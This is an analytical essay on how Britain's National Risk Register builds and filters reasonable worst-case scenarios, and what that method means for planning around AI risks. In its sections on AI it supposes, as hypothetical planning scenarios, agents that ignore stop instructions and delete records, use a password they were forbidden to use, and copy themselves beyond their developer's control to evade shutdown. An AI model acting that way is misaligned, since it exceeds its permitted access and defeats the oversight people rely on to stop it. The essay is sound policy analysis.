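# Reasonable worst-case scenarios in national risk assessment and their use for AI

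## What a national risk register is and which AI risks are at issue

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it plans for, such as floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and long power cuts. Several countries keep one. For each emergency, officials describe what might happen, estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and note what responders would need. In Britain, officials compile the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which covers the most serious risks to the country, and then publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. The UK government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026.

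National risk assessment starts by asking what could go wrong, how likely it is and what harm it would cause. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* listed these questions in its study of how Britain had prepared for a pandemic. The Inquiry defines *risk* as the possibility of bad things happening and the uncertainty of predicting what they might be. The answers help a government decide which emergencies to prepare for and which capabilities to build with its money, people and equipment. It cannot prepare separately for every disaster that someone can imagine.

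British planners avoid part of the problem by preparing for effects that many emergencies share. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the assessment, calls these common consequences. *About the National Risk Register* gives mass casualties, contaminated environments and disruption to critical services as examples. Departments then build general capabilities to deal with those effects. A hospital that loses mains power needs a generator whether a storm, a faulty switch or a hacker cut the supply. The list of risks can therefore be a sample that leaves out many causes, as long as it is varied enough to cover the main kinds of damage.

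A *hazard* is an accident or a natural event, and a *threat* is a malicious attack. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) used the words this way, and recent editions also distinguish non-malicious from malicious risks. Planners cannot estimate how many ambulances they would need for "flooding" in general, so each risk also needs a *scenario*, a description of how one such event might unfold. The British register uses a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variants. The *risk owner* is the department or agency that writes and scores the scenario.

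### Who writes it and who uses it

Each risk usually belongs to the department that already handles the subject, so the health department owns the risk of a pandemic and the energy department owns the risk of a national power outage. Experts from universities, industry and charities then challenge what the departments have written. According to the Cabinet Office, the full assessment that the government finished in autumn 2022 drew on 25,000 pieces of data.

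The Covid-19 Inquiry thought this division of labour didn't suit the largest emergencies. A pandemic closes schools, empties shops and strains public finances, and a health department can't direct the ministries responsible for them. The Inquiry recommended that the government abolish the lead-department model for such "whole-system" emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge. In its update on carrying out the recommendations, the UK government kept lead departments, arguing that they know their sectors best, but made the Cabinet Office co-leader for each whole-system risk.

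The dispute matters for AI because it may be unclear which department is responsible for a new kind of emergency. The Inquiry quoted a February 2022 government review, which found that the lead-department approach "can stall" when a novel crisis does not fall clearly within one department's remit, and that departments are sometimes reluctant to take responsibility.

Ministers are among the first users of these assessments. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his officials described pandemic influenza in a briefing as the government's highest risk. They put its annual chance at 3% and the deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000. Much of the format's appeal is that a busy minister can take in the whole assessment in two sentences, but the Inquiry later argued that this brevity is also part of its danger.

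Most of the planning happens at the local level. England has 38 local resilience forums, partnerships in which the emergency services, councils and health bodies of an area plan together, and the other nations of the UK have equivalents. The forums can see the classified assessment, and they write community risk registers for their own areas. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives examples of local concerns, including fuel deliveries to remote villages in Cumbria and the cybersecurity of local services in Gloucestershire. The national list still strongly influences the local registers. For example, the register that Staffordshire Prepared (2026), the forum for an inland English county, issued in April 2026 includes volcanic eruption and disruption to global oil trade routes.

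Local knowledge can also correct the national figures. In the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Angela Eagle, the security minister, gave an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Central government had told the Wirral, the district in north-west England where she has her seat, to expect 8,000 or 9,000 people who would need to stay at home for their own protection. Eagle said the real number was three or four times as high.

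Public bodies and companies use the register too. NHS England's *Risk management* says the register guides the body's emergency assessments, but in March 2026 NHS England's board asked how that planning fitted with its internal registers, one of which covered cyber risk but not pandemics. For businesses, Eagle described three levels of contact. Small firms get advice on protecting themselves, large and multinational firms get risk information and are expected to act on it, and operators of critical infrastructure answer to regulators. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) concluded that businesses "sit on the fringes" of resilience planning and that the country is underprepared.

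### From 2005 to the July 2026 edition

British assessments of this kind go back to at least 2005, the year after Parliament passed the Civil Contingencies Act. The Act defines an emergency in law and obliges local responders to assess the risks in their area. The government kept the results of its assessments internal for the first few years, then published the first public register in 2008.

Until 2019 the UK register was based on two internal documents. The National Risk Assessment covered domestic emergencies over five years and was the basis for contingency plans. The National Security Risk Assessment covered wider dangers, including events abroad that might harm British interests, and looked 20 years ahead. The Cabinet Office merged them in 2019 under the second name. Covid-19 arrived less than a year later, and in January 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering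 to carry out the assessment's first external review.

A revised assessment followed in 2022 and a much fuller public register in August 2023, the first to share the structure and content of the classified original, though officials still withhold some sensitive material. Risk owners used to reassess every risk in one large round, but with the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) they became able to revise a single risk whenever the evidence or circumstances change. The first revisions were modest. For example, the government moved disruption to global oil trade routes up one step on the five-point likelihood scale and rewrote the scenario for a cyber attack on health and social care.

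The July 2026 edition contains 95 risks, of which 87 are standalone and 8 are linked scenarios. For example, tidal, river and surface-water floods are linked under one number in the register and distinguished by a letter. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks, several of them digital. They include cyber attacks on data infrastructure and on the water supply, and a "digital resilience failure" modelled on the global IT outage of July 2024, which was caused by a fault at the security company CrowdStrike. Another new entry covers interference in British democracy. Among the older risks, the loss of drinking water rose to the highest impact score after further analysis of how it would affect essential services.

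### One entry from start to finish

River flooding is among the most ordinary risks in the register, and its entry has all the usual parts. The Cabinet Office published the entry, *Fluvial flooding*, in the 2023 edition and repeated its text in the 2025 edition.

The risk matrix, a small grid at the top, shows the scenario's likelihood and impact. A background paragraph explains how rivers overflow and why a warming climate will make this happen more often, and the scenario follows. After sustained heavy rain, possibly with melting snow, rivers rise over their defences in several regions and break through some of them. Homes and businesses flood, people die, and a large number of others have to evacuate, many of them needing help. Electricity and telecoms fail for days or weeks, and the water supply is also disrupted.

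The key assumptions are that it has rained for two weeks and that the flood strikes a large urban area at night, when people are asleep and harder to warn and move. A short passage on variations then describes a milder case, in which fewer defences fail, and a worse one, in which surface water floods ground that is already soaked.

The other parts of the entry exist to support the section on response capabilities. The Flood Forecasting Centre aims to give at least three days' notice. The Environment Agency leads the operational response and works through the local resilience forum, which coordinates warnings and evacuation. Responders can call on temporary barriers, mobile pumps, more than 100 specialist rescue teams, help from neighbouring areas and, if necessary, the armed forces. The Cabinet Office expects recovery to take more than two years where homes and infrastructure need major repairs.

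Despite this detail, the published text gives no figures for deaths or flooded homes, only "a large number of people" and "a substantial number of homes". Planners can still make good use of it because rivers have flooded British towns many times, there is a forecasting centre, and planners know who owns the pumps. Anyone writing an entry on AI would have to fill in the same parts with much less information.

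### Three families of AI risk

At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Methods for making them follow instructions and for monitoring what they do are still imperfect.

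It helps to sort the resulting risks by how the harm happens, because that determines which parts of a register entry an author could fill in.

In **deliberate misuse**, a person directs an AI system towards harm. The leading cases are cyber attacks and biological weapons. The register already has entries for attacks of both kinds, so AI mostly changes their likelihood and scale. According to the UK government's 2026 guide, AI can automate the launching of cyber attacks, which makes them faster and opens them to people with less skill. The public case that AI raises the risk from biological weapons is weaker. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee cited the head of MI5, the domestic security service, who believes AI is "supercharging" a range of dangers, with hacking at one end and biological weapons at the other. The warning is serious because the head of MI5 has access to secret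 intelligence, but it gives planners no estimate of how much more likely an attack has become.

**AI systems acting against instructions.** These cases can occur without anyone intending harm. A mild example might be an agent that uses a password it was told not to use. The most severe is loss of control, in which an AI system's developers or users cannot direct or stop it. These risks fit poorly into the register's two categories, malicious and non-malicious. They would presumably count as non-malicious, alongside dam failures and storms, because no malicious person is behind them, but a capable system working around its safeguards might behave more like an intelligent opponent than a storm.

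On 20 February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a written parliamentary question about whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government keeps all the risks under review and that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing challenge rather than a sudden event. The government's guide describes additions for July 2026, but none is a loss-of-control scenario. Also on 20 February, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology received a question about the risks of advanced AI. Its reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said in general terms that the government is preparing for emerging AI risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress" with transformative effects on society and national security. It was not obvious even to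 the people asking which department was responsible for the subject.

**Gradual effects on society.** AI may also do damage gradually, without any single emergency. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 register, gave two examples, an increase in harmful misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handles the technology badly. The UK government now deals with slow-moving problems of this sort in a companion document, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks under seven themes, including technology and cybersecurity. The flood entry is a poor template for such harms because they don't strike on a particular night and there is no stock of equipment to send in response.

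Real cases will fall into more than one of these categories. A foreign state that spreads masses of AI-written propaganda during an election is misusing the technology, and the new entry on interference in democracy might cover it, but the same propaganda would also speed up a gradual decline in people's trust in anything they read. If a criminal sets an AI agent to break into one company's network, and the agent spreads to others and will not stop, the incident is both a cyber attack and a loss of control.

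## What makes a worst case reasonable

British officials have reworded the definition of a reasonable worst-case scenario several times. In 2015 the UK government described it as "a challenging manifestation of the scenario after highly implausible scenarios are excluded". For the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office described it as the "worst plausible manifestation" of a risk, excluding "highly unlikely variations". The 2025 edition of the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), built by a similar method, excludes "extreme or implausible variations". The UK government's 2026 guide excludes "highly unlikely extremes".

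The changes in wording affect which scenario an author should choose. An author in 2015 needed a challenging version of the risk, while an author today needs the worst version that passes the filter. The filter has changed too. A scenario is implausible if it couldn't happen as described, and unlikely if it could happen but rarely does. A large meteorite landing on central London is plausible but extremely unlikely. None of these wordings includes a number. Officials apply a numerical floor for entry to the register, but that doesn't determine how close to the floor the worst case should be.

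The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published internal guidance that gave departments fuller instructions. Officials required a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk, backed by evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. They wanted one standard for every risk so that nobody would compare the best case of one with the worst case of another.

### Forecasts, stress tests and the worst imaginable case

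For example, UK officials assumed in the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* that up to half the population would fall ill in a flu pandemic and that up to 2.5% of those people would die. In a country of 60 million, that means 30 million patients and 750,000 deaths, the same death toll that Hancock's officials gave him in 2018.

A reasonable worst-case pandemic would kill far more people than the most likely pandemic, but fewer than the worst imaginable one. Some strains of bird flu kill a much larger share of the people they infect than ordinary flu does, and one of them might evolve to spread as easily.

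Officials calculated the 750,000 figure as if nobody would respond, taking no account of antiviral drugs, antibiotics, better hygiene or modern hospital care. This is partly why it was never a forecast, which is an estimate of what will happen that forecasters revise as data come in.

A stress test starts from the organisation and measures how much strain it can withstand. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, uses a set of "Realistic Disaster Scenarios" to test whether its syndicates could withstand a chain of extreme losses. The Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2012) describes this practice and a reverse form, in which planners look for the point where existing defences begin to fail and then decide whether to strengthen them. Planners running a reverse stress test don't have to decide beforehand which disasters are plausible.

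### The 65,000 figure of 2009

On 16 July 2009, early in the swine flu pandemic, the Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, told a press briefing that the government's reasonable worst case for planning was 65,000 deaths in the UK. About 30 people had died by then, according to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu*. The total had reached 460 when the pandemic ended in April 2010, less than a hundredth of the 65,000 in the headlines.

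Deirdre Hine reviewed the response for ministers in 2010, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published her review as evidence. She found that Donaldson had taken great care to explain that the number was for planning. Some journalists reported it responsibly, but the impression still spread that the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths. Her interviewees generally agreed that the term was unhelpful because "reasonable" suggests something fairly likely. According to the review, modellers also produced very accurate figures for the second wave, but officials never used them in public because they were still focused on the planning assumptions.

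A worst case should almost always exceed what actually happens, so the low death toll does not prove that 65,000 was a bad number. A better one was also hard to set early on, because many infected people had no symptoms and were never counted, so modellers could not tell what share of infected people died. The number was of some use to planners, since by August every region had a plan for handling that many deaths.

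MPs on the Commons Science and Technology Committee were more critical of reasonable worst cases. In UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011), the chair, Andrew Miller, called them "potentially misleading". He wanted the government to give the public a range of possibilities, with their likelihoods, and to make "most probable scenarios" a familiar idea.

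The government partly agreed, conceding in its 2011 flu strategy that many people had mistaken the worst case for the likely one. It said this was because nobody had told them how unlikely events were to exceed the worst case. That explanation seems right, although stating the probability creates another problem. At a meeting that the Foundation for Science and Technology (2010) recorded, the statistician David Spiegelhalter warned that the public would find it difficult to understand or accept a 1-in-200 risk as a "worst case".

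The Blackett review, carried out by a panel of outside experts for the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence, kept the reasonable worst case but recommended additions to it. It said departments should use probabilistic analysis where available. In this kind of analysis, experts estimate the chance of many different levels of damage, whereas a reasonable worst case gives only one level. The panel also pointed out that, even under a common standard, a "worst case" flood and a "worst case" tornado will differ in both likelihood and impact, so comparing them is inconsistent, though risk managers routinely do it.

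### The argument for drawing a line

The UK government's 2026 guide justifies the method on the grounds that planners must look beyond the most likely outcomes, and that leaving out the extremes keeps preparations proportionate. The full argument has four steps.

1. A country that plans only for the most likely version of each risk will be underprepared.
2. A country that plans for the worst version anyone can imagine will waste money.
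3. Officials can draw a defensible line between the two.
4. They should therefore plan for the worst case inside the line.

A hospital that plans for the likely case and buys enough beds for the median winter will run short in about half of all winters, and running short usually does more harm than having spare beds. In *Following the Science*, the philosophers Bradley and Roussos give the example of a regional NHS manager preparing for a surge of Covid-19 patients. Cancelling routine operations to free up space does obvious harm, but an overwhelmed hospital may be so much worse that cancelling them is justified. The Commons committee's preference for probable scenarios is consistent with this, because the MPs were discussing what to tell the public, not how many beds to buy.

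Planning for the worst imaginable case is often a waste. The Blackett panel illustrated this with a graph of two lines, the cost of repairing the damage and the cost of preventing it. Where they cross, prevention stops making economic sense. But the panel warned that this analysis would not suit every risk, and it does not fit two kinds of case. In the first, protection is cheap compared with the possible damage. A contributor to the review argued that the height of the tsunami at Fukushima might have seemed inconceivable beforehand, but that designers who admitted how little they knew about such rare waves would have had a reason to build for a higher one. In the second, the damage has no ordinary upper limit. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter in the annual report of the government's chief scientific adviser, argued that policymakers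 need to take account of improbable risks that could end humanity early. Thinking about an extreme case also takes little effort, so the waste comes from building for it.

The weakest step is the claim that officials can defend where they draw the line. In Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011), Miller told MPs that the worst case for flu used a fatality rate of 2%, based on the 1918 pandemic. Bird flu was far deadlier, but witnesses told the committee that the NHS couldn't plan for anything like it, so the 2% stayed. The committee feared that officials had based the worst case on how much they wanted to spend on planning rather than on the best evidence.

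The officials have a point, because a scenario that no hospital could cope with is of little use to a hospital planner. But by that reasoning "plausible" has come to mean "affordable", and readers of the register will mistake a budget limit for a fact about viruses. The government's own flu strategy accepted that there is "no right answer" about how severe the worst case should be and that experts may disagree.

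Lines drawn by judgement can also be plainly wrong. Officials dropped the risk of a natural disaster disrupting aviation from the assessment in 2009, despite warnings from earth scientists. In April 2010 an Icelandic volcano closed British airspace for a week. A House of Lords committee found in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the whole assessment was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks, and noted that the government had once projected 100 deaths from a new infectious disease. Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to that committee, based on interviews with twelve civil servants, said that the use of reasonable worst cases was very unclear and played down the largest risks.

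A scenario can also be too extreme. Some of Hine's interviewees objected that planners had taken the most pessimistic value for every quantity at once. Suppose a scenario depends on three independent quantities, such as how fast a disease spreads, how often it kills and how many staff stay at home, and its author gives each a value with a 1-in-20 chance of being exceeded. The chance of exceeding all three is 1 in 20 × 20 × 20, or 1 in 8,000. With five such quantities, it is 1 in 3.2 million. The combination is much more likely if the quantities tend to rise together, so the author has to know how they are related before judging whether the scenario is reasonable.

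Setting a sensible worst case doesn't guarantee that anyone will prepare for it. The flu worst case was 750,000 deaths, but in 2009 English and Welsh regions had gaps in their ability to handle even the middle range of 210,000 to 315,000. Hine thought it would be unsatisfactory for the national plan to imply a readiness that didn't exist, and recommended that ministers decide how many deaths they meant to plan for.

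### How much harm depends on the cut-off

The exact place of the line hardly matters for some risks but matters greatly for others, depending on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly the probability falls as the harm grows.

Two hypothetical kinds of disaster each kill a median of 200 people when they strike. Deaths from the first follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 50. Deaths from the second follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails. The second kind always kills at least 100 people, and the chance that it kills more than *x* people is 100/*x*. Its 95th percentile, the level that only one disaster in 20 exceeds, is where 100/*x* equals 0.05, which gives 2,000 deaths. Its 99th percentile is where 100/*x* equals 0.01, which gives 10,000.

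| Cut-off | Deaths, bell curve | Deaths, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 200 | 200 |
| 95th percentile | 282 | 2,000 |
| 99th percentile | 316 | 10,000 |
| 99.9th percentile | 355 | 100,000 |

Moving the line from the 95th to the 99th percentile raises the number of deaths to plan for by 12% under the bell curve and multiplies it by five under the heavy tail. Both lines would fit the phrase "worst plausible version, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The multiplier depends on how heavy the tail is. If the chance of exceeding *x* deaths is 100/*x* raised to the power *a*, the number to plan for grows by a factor of 5 to the power 1/*a*. It roughly doubles when *a* is 2 and grows 25-fold when *a* is one half.

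The excluded outcomes can also account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose the second kind of disaster can't kill more than a million people, so that every outcome beyond that counts as exactly a million. The average is then 100 × ln(10,000) + 100, or about 1,021 deaths per disaster. Disasters that kill more than 10,000 people contribute 100 × ln(100) + 100, or about 561 of those deaths, so a planner who stops at the 99th percentile leaves out 55% of the expected deaths.

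With enough data, analysts can estimate how heavy a distribution's tail is. A footnote in the Blackett review describes unpublished work on an airline's flight data, which measured how far along the runway its aircraft touched down at Heathrow, an airport with more than 230,000 landings a year. The distances were heavy-tailed, so an aircraft could one day touch down much farther along the runway than any had before. This implied that a jumbo jet might overshoot the runway and end up on the M25 motorway. A scenario author without comparable data has to choose the tail by judgement, and that choice might matter more than anything else in the scenario.

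### Compared with other decision rules

Philosophers and economists have several general rules for choosing under uncertainty. Under maximin, you pick the option whose worst outcome is the least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Under expected value, you multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and pick the option with the highest total. The precautionary principle has many versions, but the usual idea is that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm.

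An invented example shows how severe a reasonable worst case should be. A government can prepare for a disaster in three ways. If the disaster occurs, it has a 90% chance of being moderate, a 9.9% chance of being severe and a 0.1% chance of being extreme. The table gives the total cost of each option, including preparations, at each level of severity, in millions of pounds.

| | Moderate | Severe | Extreme | Expected cost |
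|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 5 | 500 | 10,000 | 64 |
| Standard preparation | 10 | 60 | 9,500 | 24 |
| Full preparation | 200 | 200 | 1,200 | 201 |

Maximin selects full preparation because 1,200 is the smallest number in the extreme column. Expected value selects standard preparation. The reasonable worst case also selects standard preparation if officials rule out the extreme disaster as highly unlikely and then choose the option with the smallest number in the severe column.

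If the extreme disaster were 100 times as costly, the expected cost of standard preparation would rise to about 965 and that of full preparation to only 320, so the choice based on expected value would switch to full preparation. The choice based on the reasonable worst case would not change, because officials had already excluded the extreme disaster. The method is therefore closest to maximin applied to a list without the most extreme outcomes. Probability only determines whether an outcome stays on the list, and the size of the harm from excluded outcomes has no effect on the choice.

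That picture is simplified, since real planners also consider cost when they decide what is proportionate. Bradley and Roussos would add that the method is incomplete as a decision rule. The NHS manager can use it to decide what to prepare for once the government has chosen a policy, but it can't justify the policy. Whether a million infections is plausible depends on whether the government closes the schools, so the government can't treat the million as fixed when deciding whether to close them. During the pandemic, modellers got around this by agreeing some of the key assumptions with the Cabinet Office. Bradley and Roussos suggest that this might be why the real numbers were so often worse than the "worst case".

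The best-known treatment of worst cases is *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein argued that people tend either to neglect a terrible possibility or to fixate on it without asking how likely it is. He also argued that a strict precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks of their own. The reasonable worst case is a fair answer to fixation, but it is less good at correcting neglect, because people easily forget whatever it excludes. Someone who takes precaution seriously would also act on a poorly understood danger before there is proof, whereas a British risk owner needs data, intelligence or precedent before writing the scenario.

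### Where the line falls for an AI loss of control

An official writing a loss-of-control scenario could choose from versions that range from mild to extreme. In the mildest, an AI agent in one company ignores an instruction to stop and deletes some records before engineers cut off its access. In a worse version, copies of an agent run on rented computers for weeks, and investigators can't find them all. In a still worse one, copies spread through systems that hospitals and banks depend on, and the only sure way to stop them is to shut down data centres that the country needs. In the most extreme, people permanently lose the ability to direct what AI systems do.

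It is hard to say which of these is the worst plausible one, because there is no frequency data on the severe versions and experts disagree about whether some of them could happen at all. A numerical threshold would help little, since whether a scenario meets it can depend on how officials combine the same expert estimates. In an invented example, one expert puts the chance of a severe version in the next five years at 1 in 50 and another puts it at 1 in a billion. The ordinary average is about 1 in 100, which would make the scenario a leading national risk. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for combining probabilities, is about 1 in 220,000, and officials could reasonably leave the scenario out.

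The line also depends on which experts are chosen. The Blackett panel found that people often refuse to take an improbable idea seriously because their professional community considers it too improbable. It cited the 2011 earthquake in Japan as a case of experts being surprised within their own field, since they had not thought so large an earthquake was possible on that part of the fault. Someone choosing a panel on AI could fill it with specialists who find loss of control far-fetched or with specialists who think mostly about that risk, and the two panels would sincerely disagree about what is plausible.

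British officials have disagreed about a similar problem. "Disease X" is the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic from a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. The UK Health Security Agency left Disease X out of its assessment because it did not consider the method appropriate for "an entirely hypothetical threat". The 2026 register includes it, with the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. The scenario assumes that up to half the population will have symptoms, the same share as in the 2011 flu strategy. Officials could draw on pandemics they knew, even though the pathogen is hypothetical.

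An author writing about AI has fewer precedents to draw on. The nearest are computer viruses and large IT failures such as the CrowdStrike outage. A scenario built from those would cover the disruption adequately but would miss what makes loss of control different, which is that the system works around attempts to stop it. An author who accepts only historical precedent as evidence will set the reasonable worst case near the mild end. One who also accepts laboratory tests and theoretical arguments could set it almost anywhere.

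A sensible compromise might be to build the scenario from steps that researchers have observed separately but never together, and to state which worse versions were left out and why. A hospital could use that scenario to prepare for losing its computers. It would not be a basis for deciding how tightly to regulate AI developers, because how bad a loss of control could plausibly get depends partly on that regulation. Bradley and Roussos made the same argument about pandemics.

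## How a scenario gets into the register

An author who has settled on a reasonable worst case still has to persuade other officials to accept it. The British government kept its rules for this internal until the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published them. The fullest set is in the methodology annex to the 2019 assessment (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *2019 NSRA*). Officials have since changed parts of the method, but the main steps seem to be the same.

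### Four filters and a committee

Departments keep their own long risk registers. The Cabinet Office's 2019 guidance gave them four filters for narrowing these to the risks that matter nationally.

1. The scenario must count as an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act or pose a serious threat to national security.
2. There must be a credible possibility of it happening in the next two years.
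3. It must be able to cause considerable harm and be a major challenge to respond to.
4. It should stand for a whole group of similar risks, so that the list doesn't fill up with near-duplicates.

A scenario can pass the second filter if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the next year. It can also pass if there is credible evidence that somebody has the intent and capability to carry out the attack and that the country is vulnerable to it. Officials use the second route for malicious risks, because nobody can meaningfully estimate how often a hostile state will decide to attack.

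A 1 in 100,000 chance is 0.001%, but the guidance misprints it in one place as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million and would admit risks a hundred times rarer. The correct figure matches guidance from about 2016, also published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), which required a hazard to have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years, or 1 in 100,000 a year. This threshold is very low. The bottom likelihood band in the 2026 register covers everything below 0.2% in five years, and a risk that only just met the old threshold would have a 0.005% chance over the same period, so risks in that band can differ 40-fold in likelihood.

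The 2016 guidance for the fourth filter explained how general a scenario should be. "Terrorism" is too broad to plan for, and a specific explosive at a specific site is too narrow. An explosive attack on a crowded place is about right, because the deaths, injuries and rubble would be much the same in a shopping centre as in a busy street.

A department that wants to add a risk writes a case for it, with references to the original evidence. The department can cite an emergency or exercise in Britain or abroad, new research, or a change in circumstances, such as an attacker gaining a new capability. The proposal then goes to the Risk Assessment Steering Group, a committee chaired by the Cabinet Office and made up of working-level officials from across government and the devolved administrations. They consider whether the scenario has consequences that no other entry captures, whether it is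 much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and where it would sit on the risk matrix and what that would mean for planning. The guidance has no formula for combining the answers, so the members have wide discretion.

Senior officials and ministers then approve the assessment. Roger Hargreaves, as director of the Cabinet Office's crisis unit, described the process in *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves* (2023). A steering board made up mainly of departmental directors oversees the work, a director general in the department that owns each risk signs it off, and ministers collectively agree the whole assessment.

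Other bodies help the owning department judge how plausible an attack is. Under the 2016 rules, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre agreed the scores for intent and capability, except for cyber attacks, where a separate centre did so. The government's advisers on protecting infrastructure usually agreed the scores for vulnerability. Groups of outside experts could also recommend changes, which the risk owner could reject if it gave a clear reason.

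By 2019 there were ten such groups, in fields from cyber security to behavioural science. The UK government has since replaced them with an Expert Advisory Programme, which had five groups by July 2025 and was due to gain three more by early 2026. The fields it named were human welfare, behavioural science, security, essential services, economics and vulnerable people, but not AI. A scenario about AI would therefore probably go to people who know how AI affects hospitals or markets but not how AI systems behave.

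The 2022 assessment was the largest revision since 2019. According to the UK Resilience Lessons Digest's *Learning to Read Risks* (2023), officials began to consider chronic risks separately, allowed more than one scenario for some risks and lengthened the assessment period from two years to five in some cases. It is less clear whether the filters, including the 1 in 100,000 floor, also changed, because the part of the 2022 guidance that the Inquiry disclosed (Cabinet Office, 2024) covers how risk owners should think about vulnerable groups but not how they should select risks.

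### Risks under review

Scenarios that don't get through join a list of "risks under review", which officials set aside for later consideration. The 2019 guidance gave five possible reasons:

- the impact would not be large enough to challenge central government;
- the chance of the reasonable worst case is below 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years;
- the impact is similar to that of another, more likely risk;
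- the description is so specific that officials can't carry out parts of the assessment;
- there is not enough evidence to assess the risk.

The first two reasons imply that the risk is small or remote, but the last two don't indicate how dangerous it is. So someone who doesn't find a risk in the published register can't tell whether officials thought it trivial or didn't know how to assess it.

The second reason also gives authors an incentive to write milder scenarios. The floor applies to the reasonable worst case as written, so a severe version of a risk can fall below the floor even if a milder version would clear it easily.

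### Three AI scenarios against the tests

Three invented scenarios show how the filters treat AI. In the first, a hostile group uses AI to break into a water company's control systems and shut down its treatment works. In the second, someone uses AI to help make a dangerous pathogen and releases it. In the third, an AI agent copies itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, and nobody can shut down all the copies. The table gives the likely result for each under the 2019 rules.

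| | Attack on water supply | Release of a pathogen | Agent that copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | Passes | Passes | Severe versions pass |
| Plausibility | Passes | Depends on intelligence about capability | Uncertain for lack of evidence |
| Impact | Passes | Passes | Severe versions pass |
| Not a near-duplicate | Absorbed by an existing entry | Mostly absorbed by existing entries | Partly absorbed by existing entries |

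The attack on the water supply is the easy case. The Civil Contingencies Act lists disruption to water supplies among the kinds of damage that can make an event an emergency. In July 2026, the UK government added an entry for a cyber attack on water infrastructure because of reported attacks on the sector. For an AI-assisted version, the risk owner would revise this entry, perhaps raising its likelihood. The attack would not get a separate entry, since customers lose their water whether a person or an AI wrote the malicious code. The guide to the 2026 register makes such revisions routine, because it now requires risk owners to show how long-term risks such as AI contribute to sudden emergencies.

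AI could still change what the entry needs to contain. The Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, the older entry for accidental failures, describes one or more treatment works failing in a single region. Water companies would help one another and provide alternative supplies, to vulnerable people first. An attacker who used AI to break into several companies at once could leave neighbouring companies with no water to spare. If that became plausible, the scenario would have to cover several regions.

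The cyber attack's separate entry is also a little surprising, because accidents and attacks both leave people without water and a strict reading of the fourth filter would have merged them. The steering group may have reasoned that after an attack, engineers can't trust their control systems and have to remove an intruder before they restart anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* listed new scenarios for attacks on water, digital infrastructure and police systems, which suggests the group tolerated similar overlap elsewhere. A new cause can evidently get its own entry if it changes the response enough.

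The pathogen easily passes the type and impact filters, and a population with no immunity is clearly vulnerable. Plausibility therefore depends on whether somebody has both the intent and the capability. AI mainly affects capability, which officials judge using secret intelligence, so an outsider can't tell whether the scenario passes.

The lack of a separate AI scenario might not matter much, because the register already has entries for a pandemic and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. In an extract from the 2022 assessment published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the pandemic scenario involves a novel pathogen and assumes no particular route of transmission, so a pathogen designed with the help of AI would fit. Since officials put the chance of a pandemic at 5–25% in five years, they could fairly leave out the AI version as similar in impact to a likelier risk.

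Absorbing a deliberate release into the pandemic entry is sensible for doctors and hospital managers, but the entry could miss ways in which such a release differs from a natural outbreak. An attacker could start outbreaks in several British cities on the same day, without the weeks of warning that an outbreak abroad often gives, and could strike again. The police would also have a crime to investigate. Absorbing the scenario is even less helpful for prevention. Restricting the biological advice that AI models give, or checking who orders synthetic DNA, would not stop a virus from jumping from bats to people, so a planner who looks only at the pandemic entry has no reason to consider either measure.

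### Why the self-copying agent is hard to place

In a small version of the self-copying scenario, engineers find all the copies within two weeks, and the damage is a large bill and some stolen data. Evidence for this version is easier to find, but it would not challenge central government. In a large version, copies reach systems that hospitals and banks depend on and keep returning after engineers remove them. That would be serious enough, but there is far less evidence for it. An author who makes the scenario severe enough for one filter therefore makes it harder to meet the other.

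The plausibility test makes this worse because neither of its routes suits the case. If nobody intends harm, the scenario has to take the numerical route. Even an expert who gave the large version only a 1 in 1,000 chance in five years would put it 20 times above the old floor. But the guidance requires evidence for the number, and here the experts would mostly be offering judgement.

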